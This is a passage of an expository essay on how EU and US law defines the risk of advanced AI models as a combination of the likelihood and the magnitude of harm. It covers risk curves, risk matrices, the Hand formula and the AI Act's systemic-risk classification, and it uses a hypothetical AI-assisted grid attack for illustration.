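# Systemic risk from AI models in law: combining the likelihood and the magnitude of harm

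## Risk as likelihood and magnitude of harm: the definition and the laws that use it

In the 2020s, governments began writing laws for the most capable AI models, the large neural networks behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. These laws use an idea of risk that safety engineers had used for decades. A risk has a likelihood, which is how probable a harm is, and a magnitude, which is how great the harm would be. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, defines risk by combining the probability that harm will occur with its severity. EU product laws mostly use "probability" and "severity" where other texts use "likelihood" and "magnitude".

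The European Parliament's negotiating text, available in the Digital Policy Alert database of digital regulation, included the same definition of risk alongside a second definition, of "significant risk". The second also covered the intensity and duration of the effects, and whether they could reach one person, many people or a particular group. The final Act kept only the first definition, so anything that makes a harm worse, such as how long it lasts or how many people it reaches, has to be considered under "severity".

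### The same formula in cybersecurity law

EU cybersecurity law uses a nearly identical definition. The *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), or NIS2, sets security duties for operators in sectors such as energy and transport. Its Article 6(9) defines risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, combining the "magnitude of such loss or disruption and the likelihood of occurrence of the incident". The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU regulation for software and connected devices, uses the same formula to define "cybersecurity risk" in Article 3(37). The Commission's draft, *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), only cross-referenced the NIS2 definition. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry shows the same wording in the 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities, from which the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure.

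The AI Act's formula uses the likelihood of harm, while the formula in the cybersecurity laws uses the likelihood of the incident that causes the harm. Suppose an AI model helps an attacker break into the control systems of a regional power grid and switch it off. The break-in is already an incident under NIS2, which counts any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. It would be an incident even if the intruder only copied some passwords and left. People may be injured later, but if the operators restore power within minutes, perhaps nobody is hurt. NIS2 has a separate term, "near miss", for an attack that somebody blocks in time.

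For example, suppose the chance of a shutdown is 1 in 100 a year, and one shutdown in five lasts long enough to kill people, 100 on average. Under the AI Act's wording, if deaths are the only harm counted, the probability of harm is 1 in 500 a year and its severity is 100 deaths. Under the NIS2 wording, the likelihood of the incident is 1 in 100 a year and its magnitude is 20 deaths, the average over all shutdowns. Multiplying gives 0.2 deaths a year either way. But an assessor who multiplies the NIS2 likelihood by the AI Act severity gets one death a year, which is five times too high.

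Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The stolen passwords would not qualify. A blackout that the operators repair in a day might not count as irreversible, but it would still qualify if it led to a death in a hospital without power.

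The Cyber Resilience Act also contains a stricter category, "significant cybersecurity risk", which requires a high likelihood of an incident that could have a severe negative impact. Read literally, this definition excludes an improbable but ruinous attack, which is the kind of event that laws on powerful AI models mostly target.

### Where the wording comes from

The formula is older than any of these laws. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), credits it to the 1999 edition of Guide 51. The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish this guide for people who draft safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk in almost the same words as the AI Act.

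EU product law links Guide 51 to the AI Act. The European Commission's webinar slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), place the Act within the New Legislative Framework, a common template for 26 EU acts on products such as machinery, medical devices and toys. According to the slides, the Act's definition of risk aligns with both those acts and Guide 51. The Act does not define "harm" or "hazard", but the slides give their standard meanings in product law: harm is injury or damage, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, likewise describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation.

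Guide 51 is most useful for breaking down the probability of harm, which depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The grid attack involves all three.

| Term | Meaning | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model's ability to produce working attacks on grid control systems |
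| Exposure | The circumstances in which the hazard can reach people, property or the environment | The attacker has access to the model, the control systems have a reachable flaw, and a city depends on the grid |
| Incident ("hazardous event" in Guide 51) | The event that causes the harm | The attacker opens the circuit breakers and the city goes dark |
| Harm | Injury or damage | Patients die, water pumps stop, businesses lose output |
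| Magnitude | How great the harm is if it occurs | The number of deaths, the cost of the damage |
| Likelihood | How probable the incident or the harm is over a stated period | The chance of such a blackout, or of deaths from one, within a year |

Different people can act on different rows. The company that releases the model can train it to refuse such requests and can screen its users. The grid operator can cut the control systems off from the internet, and hospitals can keep generators. Each of these measures lowers the likelihood or the magnitude of harm, but AI law places its duties on the company, which controls only part of the chain. The same model is a greater risk in a region with an old, badly defended grid than in a region with a modern one.

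The product safety approach does not fit AI models perfectly, particularly in how it treats deliberate attacks and which kinds of harm it covers. Guide 51 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but ties it to readily predictable human behaviour, with children and elderly people among its examples. A saboteur is a different sort of user. A draft European standard for AI systems from May 2026, available on the iTeh Standards page *AI Risk Management*, says explicitly in a note that foreseeable misuse can be intentional. Guide 51 also limits harm to damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. The AI Act protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law as well, and it is much less clear how to grade the severity of harm to those. The draft standard has a separate annex on this question.

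Article 3(2) also does not specify how precise an estimate of probability must be, or what period it should cover. A 1 in 500 chance of harm means little without a stated period, such as a year or the life of the model.

### Risk to objectives

A rival definition is at least as common in business. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad. A later ISO vocabulary, ISO (2022), explains that the definition is this broad because organisations increasingly use risk management to pursue opportunities as well as to ward off threats. ISO's committees knew that this was different from safety work. In their general risk vocabulary of 2002, which the standards body BSI describes in *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), they already referred readers to Guide 51 for safety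 matters.

The definitions have more in common than their wording suggests. A note in ISO 31000 adds that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood, and all four have a counterpart in the grid example. The definitions differ in whose outcomes count. A developer that applies ISO 31000 to itself looks at its own objectives, so a blackout matters to it through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. If investigators never traced the attack to its model, the blackout might hardly affect those objectives, while the residents would bear all the harm. ISO 31000 also counts good outcomes as risks, so a model selling far better than planned would qualify.

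For this reason the Commission's slides contrast the AI Act's definition with the one based on uncertainty. They also list the definition of risk among the points on which two recent ISO/IEC standards for AI, one on risk management and one on management systems, do not align with the Act. The draft European standard follows the Act in treating probability and severity as the two key components of risk, and its scope excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefer Guide 51 for the content, because protecting human life is the main objective in their field. Guide 51's approach seems sensible for public law too, because a statute that let developers measure risk against their own objectives would leave out the people it exists to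 protect.

ISO 31000 uses "likelihood" instead of "probability" because, according to its notes, English speakers often take "probability" in a narrow, mathematical sense. In the standard, "likelihood" means any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and whether expressed in numbers or in words. Many other languages use their word for "probability" that broadly. The AI Act is equally authentic in all the EU's official languages, so the English word "probability" in Article 3(2) is weak evidence that the law requires a number.

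### Models and their providers

The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to providers of certain general-purpose AI models. Here, a model is the trained network, while a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. One model can be part of thousands of systems. Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market.

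The provider is the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. In the grid example, the provider is the company that trained and released the model. A firm that builds a coding assistant on top of the model is a "downstream provider". The attacker may have reached the model through that assistant, which the original company neither designed nor runs. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to test it against, and its provider has to consider what strangers might do with it in settings the provider may never see.

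### Which models the laws pick out

Several laws reserve special duties for the most serious risks. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to manage risk, and Article 3(65) ties that term to the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act impose duties on large developers for "catastrophic risk" and set a threshold of harm in casualties or dollars. The word "systemic" came from finance, where regulators had long used it for disruptions of the financial system that damage the wider economy.

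The AI Act sorts AI systems by listed practices and uses, although the two-part definition would suggest estimating the likelihood and magnitude of harm and regulating whatever has a high combined risk. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the Act in roughly the terms of that definition. Its *Risk levels* page defines risk as the combination of the two factors and explains that the rules get stricter as the risk rises. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk and lists the practices and uses that belong in the upper ones. Software that sorts job applications, for example, is high-risk because of its purpose, and nobody first has to work out how often or how badly it wrongs applicants.

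NIS2 shows the same pattern more clearly, since it uses likelihood and magnitude together when setting a company's duties but not when deciding which companies are covered. The directive applies mainly by sector and size, so a medium-sized or larger company in a listed sector is covered regardless of how likely an attack on it is. It also covers some smaller operators, including those whose disruption "could induce a significant systemic risk", a phrase the directive leaves undefined. The word "could" requires harm of that magnitude to be possible, but doesn't require any particular likelihood. Once a company is covered, the likelihood and severity of incidents help determine which security measures are proportionate, under the article reproduced on the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV* page.

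There are practical reasons to select models by something other than risk. A regulator can quickly check a company's size or a product's purpose, while the chance that a new model will help someone black out a city may be impossible to estimate well. Proxies are also familiar in product safety. OPSS, the United Kingdom's product-safety regulator, notes that some regimes use the likelihood of non-compliance as a proxy for the likelihood of harm. But a proxy may not match what it stands for, and a law that defines risk as a combination of likelihood and magnitude may select models by only one of the two, or by neither. An AI model can fall under the heaviest duties before anyone has estimated how likely it is to cause harm, while a less advanced model with a high and well-documented chance of doing moderate damage can escape them.

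## What it means to combine likelihood and magnitude

The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of probability and severity. Neither this definition nor the one in Guide 51 specifies multiplication, though many people take "combination" to mean that. The word can be read in at least five ways, and the choice of reading can change which of two risks ranks higher.

Two hypothetical risks illustrate the differences. The frequent risk has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing ten people. The rare risk has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing a million people.

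The most familiar way to combine likelihood and magnitude is to calculate the expected loss. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an online engineering textbook, defines this as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Engineers usually state the probability per year, so a risk measured in money is expressed in euros per year. If several outcomes are possible, the assessor multiplies the probability of each by its loss and adds the results. By this measure, a frequent risk and a rare one are equal if both have an expected loss of one death a year.

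A looser reading accepts any formula whose result rises when either the likelihood or the magnitude rises. Multiplying the two qualifies. So does multiplying the likelihood by the magnitude raised to the power 1.2, which makes the rare risk ten times as great as the frequent one, or by the square root of the magnitude, which makes the frequent risk about 300 times as great as the rare one. All such formulas agree on which risk is greater only when one is at least as likely and at least as harmful as the other, so this reading helps very little in comparing rare catastrophes with more frequent, smaller harms.

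A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, the bands can be words, such as "remote" and "catastrophic", or numerical ranges, such as one to ten deaths. Each cell carries a rating, such as "low" or "high". If the top severity band starts at ten deaths, both invented risks fall in it. The rare one is less likely, so it can never get the higher rating, and its 999,990 deaths beyond the first ten do not affect its rating.

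A risk curve shows how often per year, on average, harm reaches or exceeds each size. The curve for the frequent risk stays at 1 in 10 up to ten deaths and then drops to zero. The curve for the rare risk stays at 1 in a million up to a million deaths. Neither curve is higher at every size of harm, so the curves alone don't determine which risk is greater.

Finally, a law can set one condition for likelihood and another for magnitude, and require both. The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of "significant cybersecurity risk" works roughly like this. A rule that covered only harms of at least 100 deaths with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 1,000 would exclude both the frequent and the rare risk. But it would cover a yearly 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths, where the expected loss is only a tenth of a death a year.

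Risk can also mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time, as Paté-Cornell notes. This definition leaves out magnitude, so it can't be the one in Article 3(2). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't settle how to combine likelihood and magnitude, since it lets developers choose among several formats for their estimates.

### Whether equal expected losses deserve equal treatment

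A risk-neutral regulator looks only at expected loss, so it would spend the same amount to remove either of two risks that each cause one death a year on average. The moral case for this is that a person's death matters as much whether they die alone or with a million others. If both risks threaten everyone equally in a country of 100 million people, each resident's chance of dying is 1 in 100 million a year either way, so someone thinking only of their own survival has no reason to prefer one. The practical case is that a regulator who counts each death in a catastrophe as ten will pay up to ten times as much to prevent it, and could save more lives on average by spending that money on preventing ordinary accidents.

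Nobody will ever observe that average for the rare risk, though. Over a century, the frequent risk would cause about ten incidents and 100 deaths, with a less than 3 in 100,000 chance of no incidents. Over the same period, the rare risk would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and would otherwise kill nobody.

Some arguments for taking the rare risk more seriously are compatible with risk neutrality. A count of deaths leaves out much of the harm. An event that kills a million people could also overwhelm hospitals, stop food deliveries and leave the recovery without many of the people who would have organised it, so the total harm may be far more than 100,000 times the harm from an event that kills ten. A regulator can include this further harm in the magnitude and then multiply by the likelihood as before.

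The estimate for the rare risk is also less reliable. A few decades of records can roughly confirm a yearly chance of 1 in 10, but not 1 in a million, so the smaller figure rests on a model of how the incident would happen, and that model may be wrong. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysts have missed something and the true likelihood is 1 in 1,000, the overall probability is about 11 in a million, and the expected loss rises from one death a year to eleven. The same degree of doubt could raise the expected loss from the frequent risk by at most 9 per cent.

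Frequent incidents also let regulators learn, because after ten deaths investigators can look for the cause and the government can tighten the rules. If a million people have already died, any correction comes too late for most of the people it should have protected.

A regulator who is risk-averse in the strict sense would still prefer the frequent risk to the rare one after including all of this in the estimates, because the rare one's worst case is so bad. That preference leads to more deaths on average, so people can reasonably reject it. Doubt about very small probabilities seems a better reason to treat the two risks differently, since it should persuade even someone who only wants to minimise deaths.

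In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five use probabilistic assessment alongside deterministic guarantees against events the industry regards as unacceptable. To give a deterministic guarantee, engineers show that a design withstands a specified event, however improbable. The comparison is evidence that these industries give catastrophes special treatment instead of relying on averages alone, but it doesn't establish how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI but concede that they are hard to give, because developers train models on data and can't fully explain how the resulting models work.

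### Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the engineering consultants Kaplan and Garrick made the classic argument against reducing risk to the product of probability and damage. They said that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets, *R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}.

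Take the attack on the power grid, with its 1 in 100 chance of a shutdown each year. The analysis might contain three scenarios, with these invented figures:

| Scenario | Yearly likelihood | Deaths | Yearly likelihood of an outcome at least this bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators restore power within minutes | 80 in 10,000 | 0 | 100 in 10,000 |
| The city stays dark for days | 18 in 10,000 | 50 | 20 in 10,000 |
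| The city stays dark for weeks | 2 in 10,000 | 550 | 2 in 10,000 |

To draw the risk curve, the analyst lists the scenarios from least to most harmful, adds up their likelihoods starting with the most harmful, and plots each running total against the number of deaths. The result looks like a staircase. Each scenario stands for a category of similar events, so Kaplan and Garrick smoothed the staircase into a curve. The best-known curves of their day came from the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which plotted the frequency of deaths from air crashes, dam failures and other man-made causes.

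Kaplan and Garrick found the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They objected that, for a single scenario, multiplication equates an improbable disaster with a likely small accident, which is "clearly not the same thing at all". For several scenarios, it gives only the mean of the curve. In the grid example, the mean is 0.2 deaths a year, which doesn't show that more than half of the expected deaths come from a blackout that happens once in 5,000 years.

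This is a strong argument about how to describe a risk, but it doesn't show that the rare disaster is worse. A risk-neutral regulator could accept that the curve holds more information and still rank risks by the mean.

Kaplan and Garrick also acknowledged that when the curves for two designs cross, nobody can say which risk is greater without a further rule. One such rule is a utility function, which gives each size of damage a weight and lets the analyst average the weights. Weights proportional to the damage give expected loss again, while weights that grow faster than the damage make catastrophes count for more. Kaplan and Garrick warned that either version discards a great deal of information. They suggested that a decision-maker might do better to look at both sets of curves and ask whether the preferable one is worth the extra money.

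Different kinds of damage complicate the assessment further, because deaths and property losses each need their own axis, which turns the curve into a surface. An assessor applying the AI Act would need another axis for fundamental rights, where severity is hard to grade.

A curve can also look more certain than it is. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, how often something happens over many trials, from probability, a degree of belief. Analysts rarely know the true frequency of a scenario, so the full definition replaces the single curve with a family of curves. For example, analysts might be 90 per cent confident that the true frequency lies at or below one of these curves. If two AI models had overlapping families of curves, a regulator would have little basis for calling one of them riskier.

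Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category for all the scenarios nobody had thought of, and estimating its likelihood partly from the fact that none of them had happened yet. This method is more helpful for reactors with long operating records than for a new AI model, because even a scenario with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 has an 81 per cent chance of not occurring in the model's first two years.

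On this view, risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two rational people with the same evidence should judge the risk to be the same, but a developer usually knows much more about its model than the regulator does.

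Touzet and colleagues apply the triplets to AI and find that most public estimates stop before the risk analysis is complete. Developers measure what a model can do, which is an input to that analysis, but a decision requires estimates of how likely harm is and how large it would be. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show who would attack the grid, how often they would succeed, or how many people would die.

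### Risk matrices

Drawing a risk curve takes numbers that assessors often lack, which helps explain why matrices are so popular. The UK government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. In the best-known critique of matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that there was little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

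A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, when risk is measured as likelihood times severity. A simple matrix might score both from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. Risks above 0.5 on both scales are rated high, risks below 0.5 on both are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. A risk that scores 0.51 on both scales is then rated high, while one with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99 is rated medium, although its product is almost twice as large (about 0.49 compared with 0.26). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reproduces an example of the same inversion from Cox's work, involving fuel leaks and a United States military standard.

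A risk matrix will misrank some risks even with better cut-off points. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. Risks with the same product of likelihood and magnitude lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges. The curve therefore cuts through cells, and some risks in a higher-rated cell will have smaller products than some in a lower-rated one.

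Cox therefore set three more modest requirements. Every risk in the top category should have a larger product than every risk in the bottom category. As both terms increase steadily, the rating should not jump straight from the bottom category to the top. Cells that contain equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the two extremes. He proved that any matrix meeting all three must give its lowest rating to every cell in the lowest severity band or the lowest likelihood band. For a three-by-three grid with three colours, only one colouring meets the requirements.

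The part about likelihood is awkward for laws on catastrophic harm, because a regulator who wants the matrix to agree with expected loss must give the lowest rating to every harm in the lowest likelihood band, even one that would kill a million people. That band reaches down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains risks with almost no expected loss. The regulator can still colour that cell red, and may have good reasons to, but the matrix then gives catastrophe extra weight and no longer matches the product of likelihood and magnitude.

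Matrices do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern. If the likelihood and severity of every risk add up to 0.75, for example, the four-cell grid rates a risk with a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.3 as low, with a product of 0.135. It rates a risk with a likelihood of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 as medium, although the product is only 0.09. Every risk rated low in this example has a larger product than every risk rated medium, so tossing a coin would rank them more accurately, and Cox called such ratings "worse than useless".

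Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on Canadian data for twelve infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order, but its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added artificial data points based on the pattern in the real ones. The test was limited because none of the real infections fell in the higher risk categories.

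Their figures also show how much a product depends on the severity scale. The researchers scored severity by judgement, in powers of ten, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for the worst. HIV, at about one donor in a million, has a product of 0.1. TT virus, a mild infection in three donors out of ten, has a product of 3, so it ranks as thirty times the risk. If the researchers had given HIV a severity of 10 million, its product would have been 10, higher than that of TT virus. An assessor of AI models who scores a blackout against a breach of fundamental rights faces the same problem and has less data to work with.

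Defenders of matrices value them mainly for the conversations they produce. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and prompts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that inexperienced or biased users can get misleading results. In a reply to Cox, he objects that Cox's examples defined consequences poorly and barely described the levels of likelihood, whereas serious users define both. Good definitions help people agree on a cell, but they don't change the grid's geometry. In *The risk matrix approach*, a medical team reports that a five-by-five grid helped it weigh probability and impact when writing guidelines. The team's decisions also took account of cost and the wish to avoid the worst outcome, even if it was very rare.

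Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that risk matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions, which seems right for AI too. They also quote an ISO standard's warning that users can't add ratings together or treat a particular number of low risks as equal to a medium one. If a model has fifty possible misuses, each rated low, the total risk may still be large, and the matrix won't show it.

### The Hand formula

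Even a perfect estimate of risk doesn't determine what anyone should do about it. American lawyers know one way to derive a duty from such an estimate through *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York harbour. Six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak.

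The federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner should bear part of the loss from its sinking. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if it does (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution if *B* is less than *P* multiplied by *L*.

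Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that the attendant must be free to leave the barge at times. He held only that, in those conditions, it was fair to expect an attendant on board during daylight working hours unless there was some excuse for his absence. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

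A precaution seldom removes a risk completely, so it is best to compare its burden with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a security measure cuts the chance of the grid shutdown from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200. Expected deaths then fall from 0.2 to 0.1 a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at €5 million, the measure is worth up to €500,000 a year. The developer should adopt it if it costs €100,000 a year but need not if it costs €2 million a year. The original risk of 0.2 deaths a year is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to determine whether the measure is justified.

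Hand's formula multiplies the probability of harm by its magnitude, so it requires the same precautions against a frequent, small harm as against a rare, large one if the products are equal. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article, lists this neglect of risk aversion among the formula's recognised faults, along with the need to put a price on life. The article itself criticises the practice of adding up burdens and losses across everyone affected. In the 1970s, the carmaker Ford argued that an $11 safety feature for its Pinto would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million of damage, but the jury still found Ford negligent. The article proposes starting with individuals, by comparing the highest burden on any one person with the highest expected loss to any one person. In the Pinto case, this means comparing a few dollars on the price of a car with one person's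 risk of burning to death.

Comparing each person's chance of harm can make a frequent risk more urgent than a rare catastrophe, reversing the usual priority, even when both have an expected loss of one death a year. If the frequent risk always falls on the same ten workers at one plant, each of them has a 1 in 10 chance of dying every year. If the rare risk falls on a city of a million, each resident's chance is 1 in a million. By this comparison the workers' risk is far more urgent, which a regulator who looks only at the size of the worst case would miss.

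Hand came to doubt that anyone could calculate with his formula. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he called such attempts "illusory" and thought they served, at most, to focus attention on whichever factor decides the case. *Sleight of Hand*, another law article, denies that the formula captures what negligence means in American law but grants that its three factors are often sensible to consider. The formula is probably most useful to AI regulators as a reminder to ask how much of a burden a safeguard imposes and how much harm it would prevent.

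Kaplan and Garrick, writing as engineers, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it. A large risk may be acceptable if the benefits are great enough, and a small one may be unacceptable if somebody could remove it cheaply. The alternative to weighing costs and benefits is a fixed limit, either a single number or a line on a risk curve. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators compare developers' estimates with limits set in advance. Ziosi and colleagues put the choice of criteria in the first stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or estimates a risk. Choosing the limit early matters because a developer that has already trained its model and seen the estimate has an interest in where the limit falls.

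## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, most providers of general-purpose models mainly have duties concerning transparency and copyright. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the harm their models could do, under Article 55. The meaning of "systemic risk" therefore determines which providers have to consider the likelihood and magnitude of harm.

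Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their negative effects on fundamental rights, people's health and safety, public security or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model's provider to the firms that build products on it and the people who use those products.

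The attack on a power grid could meet all three conditions. It may be that only the newest models can find the flaws in the grid's control software. A long blackout would endanger patients and close businesses across a region, and every coding assistant built on such a model might let its users find the same flaws.

Most of the definition concerns magnitude. "Significant", "reach", "society as a whole" and "at scale" all describe size, though the Act attaches no number of deaths or euros to any of them. Much less of the definition concerns likelihood. The negative effects must be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", which excludes harms that nobody could have anticipated. But an assessor may be able to foresee both a harm with a 1 in 10 chance and one with a 1 in a million chance, so the phrase doesn't help rank them. The words "can be propagated" require only a possibility. Otherwise, likelihood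 enters only through Article 3(2)'s definition of "risk".

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the recital that explains the definition. Its examples include major accidents, weapons development, cyberattacks, disinformation, harmful bias, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The last of these fits the blackout well. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. It also lists factors that mostly affect likelihood, such as the model's access to tools, how its provider releases it, and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. The recital doesn't explain how to weigh any of these against the size of the harm.

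### How a model enters the category

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) or other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers). The total includes operations used in other steps that improve the model, such as fine-tuning it or generating artificial training data.

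By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition or the provider learns that it will. A company planning a large training run can know this before the model exists, and so before anyone can test what it can do.

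When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the arguments if they are not substantial enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the provider has to make this case from the model's capabilities. A provider might say that its model could help someone black out a city but that its filters block every such request. This argument is about the likelihood of harm, so an assessment confined to capabilities would ignore it. Ignoring it makes some sense, since filters can fail and users can sometimes remove them.

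The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact without meeting the capability condition. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces them on its page *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Each criterion has some connection to the likelihood of harm, its magnitude, or both, but none is an estimate of either.

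| Annex XIII criterion | What it indicates | Which term of risk it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters; (b) quality or size of the data set; (c) training compute | Capability, indirectly | Both: more people could cause harm, and experts could cause worse harm |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The kinds of harm that are possible | Mainly magnitude |
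| (e) Benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools | Capability, more directly | Both |
| (f) Reach in the internal market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | How widely firms have built the model into their work | Magnitude for a fault in the model; likelihood for misuse |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | How many people use the model | The same as for (f) |

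In Guide 51's terms, these criteria cover the hazard and part of the exposure, but not the incident or the harm. Two models with the same capabilities and user numbers would score the same even if one ran on a monitored service and anyone could download the other and remove its safeguards. The criteria also leave out defensive uses. A model that is good at finding flaws in grid software could help the operator fix them before an attacker exploits them, and greater capability would then lower the likelihood of a blackout.

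It is also unclear whether high-impact capabilities are enough on their own for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51, read literally, makes them sufficient. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page goes further, since under the recital either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact through reach is enough. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a model must also present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, because otherwise the Act would cover an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards that posed no such risk. The right of rebuttal supports their view, since it allows for a model that has the capabilities but not the risk. But the provider bears the burden of proof and success is meant to be exceptional under the Act, so in practice capabilities will usually determine the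 classification.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. They did not change the classification rules. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which marks amended passages in the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to the threshold of 10^25.

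Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold chosen to single out a few leading models will cover more and more ordinary ones.

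### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues identify three ways to read the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities. On the category reading, the type of risk, such as cyberattacks or bioterrorism, must arise only with the most advanced models. On the level reading, the type of risk can already exist, but its level must be significantly higher with the most advanced models. On the presence reading, the risk only has to come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if older ones have it too.

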